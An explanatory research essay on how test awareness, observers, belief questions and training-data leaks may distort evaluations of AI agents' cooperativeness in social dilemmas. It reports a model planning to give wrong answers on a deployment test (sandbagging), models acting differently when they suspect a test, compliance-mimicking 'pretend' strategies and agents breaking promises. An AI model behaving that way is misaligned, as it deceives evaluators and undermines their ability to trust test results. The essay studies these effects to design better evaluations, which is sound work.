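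Tests of cooperativeness can also fail because the tester does not recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding a third action, "pretend", which serves a misaligned system's aims but looks like compliance. The extorting strategy that emerged in reinforcement learning works similarly in social dilemmas, exploiting a partner while looking much like tit-for-tat. A tester who only counted cooperative moves would miss this strategy even if the test were indistinguishable from real use.

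Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these simple models as descriptions of reality. The models assume that a system pursues consistent aims competently, but a system that recognises a test does not always behave that way. In one case they reproduce, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised a test of its readiness for deployment, in which a high biology score would rule it out. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the real test might be of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

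### How often models recognise a test, and what follows

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's essay on agent properties, Tilli warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. She cites five works in support, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025).

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, measured models' recognition that they were being tested and also changed it. They gave three open reasoning models pairs of harmful requests that differed only in a detail, such as a web address, that was plausible in one version and obviously fictional in the other. A second language model searched the reasoning models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

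The models showed such signs in 7 to 23 per cent of cases on these requests and on a standard set of harmful ones. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may not mention its suspicion. Requests with plausible details still raised suspicion, and they made up 43 per cent of the suspicious cases for QwQ, one of the models. None of the requests were games, so these rates do not measure how often models recognise a prisoner's dilemma as a test.

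Abdelnabi and Salem then trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether a passage of reasoning mentioned a test. The classifier gave them a direction in that activity associated with test awareness. By editing the model's weights along this direction, they could raise QwQ's rate of stated suspicion from 18 to 58 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent.

To see how this affected behaviour, they gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University and forging one for "Test University". The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model carried out.

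| | Real name: unedited | Less aware | More aware | Fictional name: unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **QwQ** | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| **Qwen3** | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| **Distill-Qwen** | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen were more willing to do harmful tasks when they were made more aware of being tested, perhaps because a test has no victims. Qwen3 was about twice as willing when it was made less aware, which suggests that it had been holding back because it suspected a test. A safety test would therefore make Qwen3 look safer than it is and could make the other two look more dangerous than they are. The effects differed even though all three models come from or build on the Qwen family.

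Qwen3's compliance may instead have risen because editing the weights weakened its refusals in general, since it rose after both edits, though only slightly after the one that increased awareness. Testing edits of the same size in random directions would help to rule this out. The effect also depended on the kind of task. Steering did not significantly change how often the models complied with the first two sets of requests, which mostly asked for text.

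Comparing the runs in which QwQ mentioned a test with those in which it did not, instead of steering the model, would have been misleading about the effect of suspicion. Before any editing, QwQ carried out 16 per cent of the requests when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not, but inducing suspicion made it more compliant with the later tasks. Abdelnabi and Salem think the gap arose because the requests that did not prompt suspicion were less harmful. The same problem could arise in a social dilemma if the games that look most artificial also have the strongest temptation to defect.

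In such a dilemma, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model that recognises a test might cooperate more to make a good impression or defect more because nobody loses real money. It might also give whichever answer it associates with game theory textbooks.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, varied what agents believed about observers through a "critical notice" in the prompt that described who, if anyone, was observing. They ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each among four copies of GPT-5.2, with 20 debates in each of five conditions. The main measure was the change in vocabulary variety (different words divided by total words) between the first and last of ten rounds.

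| What the notice told the agents | Increase in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| **University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you** | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| **You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named)** | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| **An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you** | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| **Nobody is monitoring you** | 20.6% | 1,198 |
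| **Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you** | 17.7% | 1,239 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the highest and lowest figures for word variety differed significantly. The difference between agents monitored by researchers and agents monitored by nobody, which matters most here, was not significant. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human evaluators affect the agents more than automated ones do, but that difference is 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect is that agents with a passive audience wrote messages about 3 per cent longer.

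They report that, in the four conditions they ran twice, the averages differed by at most half a point between runs. This is surprisingly close, because with this much variation between debates we would expect two independent runs of 20 debates to differ by one or two points. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the smaller differences.

The experiment did not measure cooperation, and wording can vary without any difference in choices. Every condition also included a notice about monitoring. An emphatic statement that nobody is watching may itself seem suspicious, so the "unmonitored" agents may not have behaved as they would in ordinary use.

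*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup closer to a social dilemma with observers. Five agents play a 20-round public goods game, and one serves as a manager who sees each contribution and can punish or reward the others. Before contributing, agents can announce how much they will give. The researchers count a promise as broken if the contribution differs from the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter.

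The experiment varied who could see the punishments. In the transparent version, every agent saw whom the manager punished and why. In the hidden version, only the punished agent knew, and in the anonymous version that agent saw only that it had lost tokens.

| Broken promises | Transparent | Hidden | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| **Grok 3** | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
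| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

GPT-4o's rate rose from 0 per cent in the transparent version to 2.4 per cent in the anonymous one, while Qwen Plus stayed at about 21 per cent in both. Seyedin and colleagues compare the result to the effect of "watching eyes" on people and conclude that honesty depends on accountability.

However, the manager saw every contribution in all three versions, so the workers were equally observed. The versions differ in what the workers could learn about punishment, so they vary incentives and information. The differences in results are also small. Five trials can produce at most 500 public messages, so GPT-4o's 2.4 per cent is at most 12 broken promises, which could all come from one game.

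Much larger differences seem to arise by chance in this study. Gemini contributed something in 96 per cent of cases in one experiment without a manager or communication, but in only 55.5 per cent in another with apparently the same set-up. Seyedin and colleagues give no margins of error and advise caution about differences of a few points.

The researchers also told agents that the other players were human, AI, a mixture or unknown. Cooperation changed by less than five points in five of the six models. But these models already cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time, and even a one-token contribution counted as cooperation, so there was little room for an increase. The result does not show that agents would ignore a human evaluator outside the game.

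A limited search found no experiments that vary test awareness, or monitoring by an evaluator, inside a social dilemma. The claim that evaluation changes how much agents cooperate therefore appears untested.

Sceptics can reasonably answer Kovařík and colleagues with evidence from other settings, where observation had a small effect on language and greater awareness of a test made two models more willing to do harm. If models systematically performed for their evaluators, we would expect them to look better whenever they suspected a test. The results are therefore good evidence against such a general tendency in current models, but weaker evidence about more capable systems, which are the main concern of Kovařík and colleagues. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, testers cannot correct for it without measuring it separately in each one.

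### Questions that change the answer

Researchers often ask players what they expect their partner to do, because the answer can help distinguish a selfish player from a pessimistic one, but asking can also change how they play. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) reports that Rutström and Wilcox (2009) compared paid and unpaid questions about beliefs in a repeated game and found that paying for answers affected how people played.

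Paying people for accurate judgments about their choices can give them a reason to choose differently. In Pęski and Stewart's example, someone takes a multiple-choice test and then earns money for correctly judging whether their answer was right. If they don't know the right answer, they may do better by choosing an obviously wrong one and then reporting with complete confidence that it is wrong.

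The same thing can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player thinks its partner is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to always defect. After making its first move, but before seeing the partner's, the player can earn 2 points by correctly predicting the partner's second move. If the player defected, either kind of partner will defect next, so the player is certain to earn the 2 points. If it cooperated, it can only guess, and will earn 1 point on average. Asking for the prediction therefore makes defection worth 1 point more relative to cooperation.

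Pęski and Stewart work out which questions avoid this problem. A question is always safe if it asks about the player's own expected payoff in the game. Let $x$ be that payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The player reports a number $y$, and a computer draws a random number $z$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is larger than $y$, the player wins a prize with probability $z$, and otherwise with probability $x$. The overall chance of winning is

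$$xy + \frac{1-y^2}{2},$$

which is highest when the player reports honestly ($y = x$). It then equals $(1+x^2)/2$, which rises with $x$. The move that earns most in the game therefore also gives the best chance of the prize, and the player has no reason to change it. By contrast, in many decision problems no payment scheme can safely reward an honest answer to "How likely is it that you made the best choice?"

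This theory deals only with incentives. Pęski and Stewart note that the effect Rutström and Wilcox found may have had more to do with how people think. For example, the question may have made them pay more attention to their opponent. An unpaid question could do the same. With language models, this is probably a greater risk than changed incentives, because a question and its answer can stay in the prompt and influence every later move.

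Some researchers keep questions out of the game because they could affect how agents play. Tonini and Galke left their comprehension questions out of the prompts that agents saw during play. Huynh and colleagues asked about expected payoffs in separate conversations, and average contributions in those games were within 0.5 units (out of 40) of those in the original games. Because the playing agents never saw the questions or answers, this agreement shows that the results are repeatable but doesn't show that asking questions during play is harmless.

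*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a trust game. A player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner, the experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. The models first stated how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send, then played as 50 characters with different traits. The study also put the models' stated beliefs back into the prompt.

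The models' stated beliefs often did not match how they played. Adding a model's own stated beliefs to its prompt improved the match for some models, while beliefs the researchers imposed tended to worsen it. A tester who leaves an agent's stated expectations in its prompt may therefore help create the consistency they meant to measure. These models were playing characters, though, so an agent playing as itself could respond differently.

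A direct test would compare three versions of a game: one without questions, one in which the agent states its expectation and keeps the answer in its prompt, and one with an irrelevant question of the same length. The irrelevant question is needed because even sentences about the colour of the sky can make agents switch less often.

Adding messages can have a much larger effect. Seyedin and colleagues found that, in groups without a manager, average cooperation was 59 per cent in silence and 92 per cent when agents could send public messages. Grok's rate rose from 4.5 to 95 per cent. If a tester adds a public channel only to record what agents intend to do, the result may be a poor guide to how agents behave when they cannot talk. Asking agents to write out their reasoning before each move could also change how much they cooperate, although experiments have found conflicting effects.

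### When the game is in the training data

Models were probably trained on discussions of famous games. These discussions include both the proof that defection dominates and praise for tit-for-tat, so it is unclear whether they make a model more or less cooperative.

Training a model to score well on a particular game should make it cooperate more in that game, but it may learn only to choose the cooperative option when it sees a familiar payoff table. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar case with digital organisms. Researchers wanted organisms that replicated slowly and checked their replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

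This can happen without developers intending it. Models learn from a large part of the internet, and some can search it during a test. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the most useful benchmarks also leave the most traces online, because people discuss and reuse them. They suggest research on tests that resist such leaks, including unpublished datasets.

Researchers could test whether training on published games changes how models play them by writing two equivalent sets of games, publishing one and keeping the other secret. If later models cooperated more than earlier ones in the published set only, training on that set would be a likely cause. Researchers could check that the sets were equivalent by testing models trained before publication, which should play both sets alike. In the Concordia contest, scores were higher on public scenarios, which gives some reason to expect a gap,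 although the teams there had adapted their own code rather than the model.

### The same payoffs as a game and as a job

The most direct way to test whether recognising a social dilemma affects cooperation is to present the same dilemma both as a named game and as ordinary work. Suppose two agents are writing reports for different clients, and each has notes that the other needs. Tidying its notes takes an agent 1 hour and saves the other agent 3 hours. Each decides without seeing the other's choice, and they will not work together again. The table shows the hours each agent saves, with the row agent's first.

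| | Partner tidies its notes | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy the notes** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Do not tidy them** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because not tidying saves an agent 1 hour whatever the partner does, but both do better if both tidy than if neither does. In the game version, the prompt includes the name "prisoner's dilemma" and the same table with points instead of hours. Both versions should state the same goal, such as getting the best result for oneself, since a sentence about the goal can change a model's choices completely.

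The story could change the model's behaviour between the work version and the game for reasons other than the model recognising a test, as it does in ordinary framing experiments. Researchers could therefore run each version with and without a sentence saying that the session evaluates the model's cooperativeness. If adding the sentence changes behaviour in the work version but not in the game, the model may already have been treating the game as a test.

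A sentence announcing an evaluation might also work as a hint to cooperate. With open models, researchers could avoid the hint by steering test awareness up or down, as Abdelnabi and Salem did, and comparing the results with those from random edits of the same size. They should wait until the agent has made its choice before asking it whether the session looked like a test.

The work story must also have the intended payoffs. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers and a language model to write scenarios with a given game structure. Both had serious difficulty writing them and judging whether others had succeeded. In the example above, an agent might assume that a client would reward helpfulness or that the two agents would meet again, and either assumption would change the game. Researchers could ask separate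 copies of the model to work out the payoff table from each story, and discard any story from which the copies cannot recover it.

**How many games are enough.** Suppose agents cooperate in a share $p_1$ of games in one version and $p_2$ in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need approximately

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

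independent games per condition. For a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, this is $7.85 \times 0.45 / 0.01$, or about 350. A fall to 50 per cent needs only about 90 games, but a fall to 65 per cent needs about 1,370. With ten games per condition, researchers could reliably detect only a fall from 70 per cent to below about 20 per cent.

Repeated rounds are a poor substitute for more games. If the choices within a ten-round game have a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as 1.8 independent choices. Researchers would then need about 190 such games, instead of the 35 they would need if the choices were independent.

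The choice of stories matters for the same reason, because 350 games with one story would show only how the model reacts to that story. Spreading the games over ten stories is better, but games that share a story will still tend to have similar results. If the correlation between those results is even 0.05, the 350 games provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

The effect of being evaluated is harder to detect when a model rarely recognises that it is being tested. If recognising a test lowers cooperation by 30 percentage points, but the model recognises it in only one game in five, average cooperation falls by just 6 points, for example from 70 to 64 per cent. Researchers need about 960 games per condition to detect a drop of that size, so a smaller experiment could miss the effect.

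Researchers who find no difference should report how large an effect they can rule out. If agents cooperate in 70 per cent of 350 games in each version, the true difference could still be about 7 percentage points in either direction.
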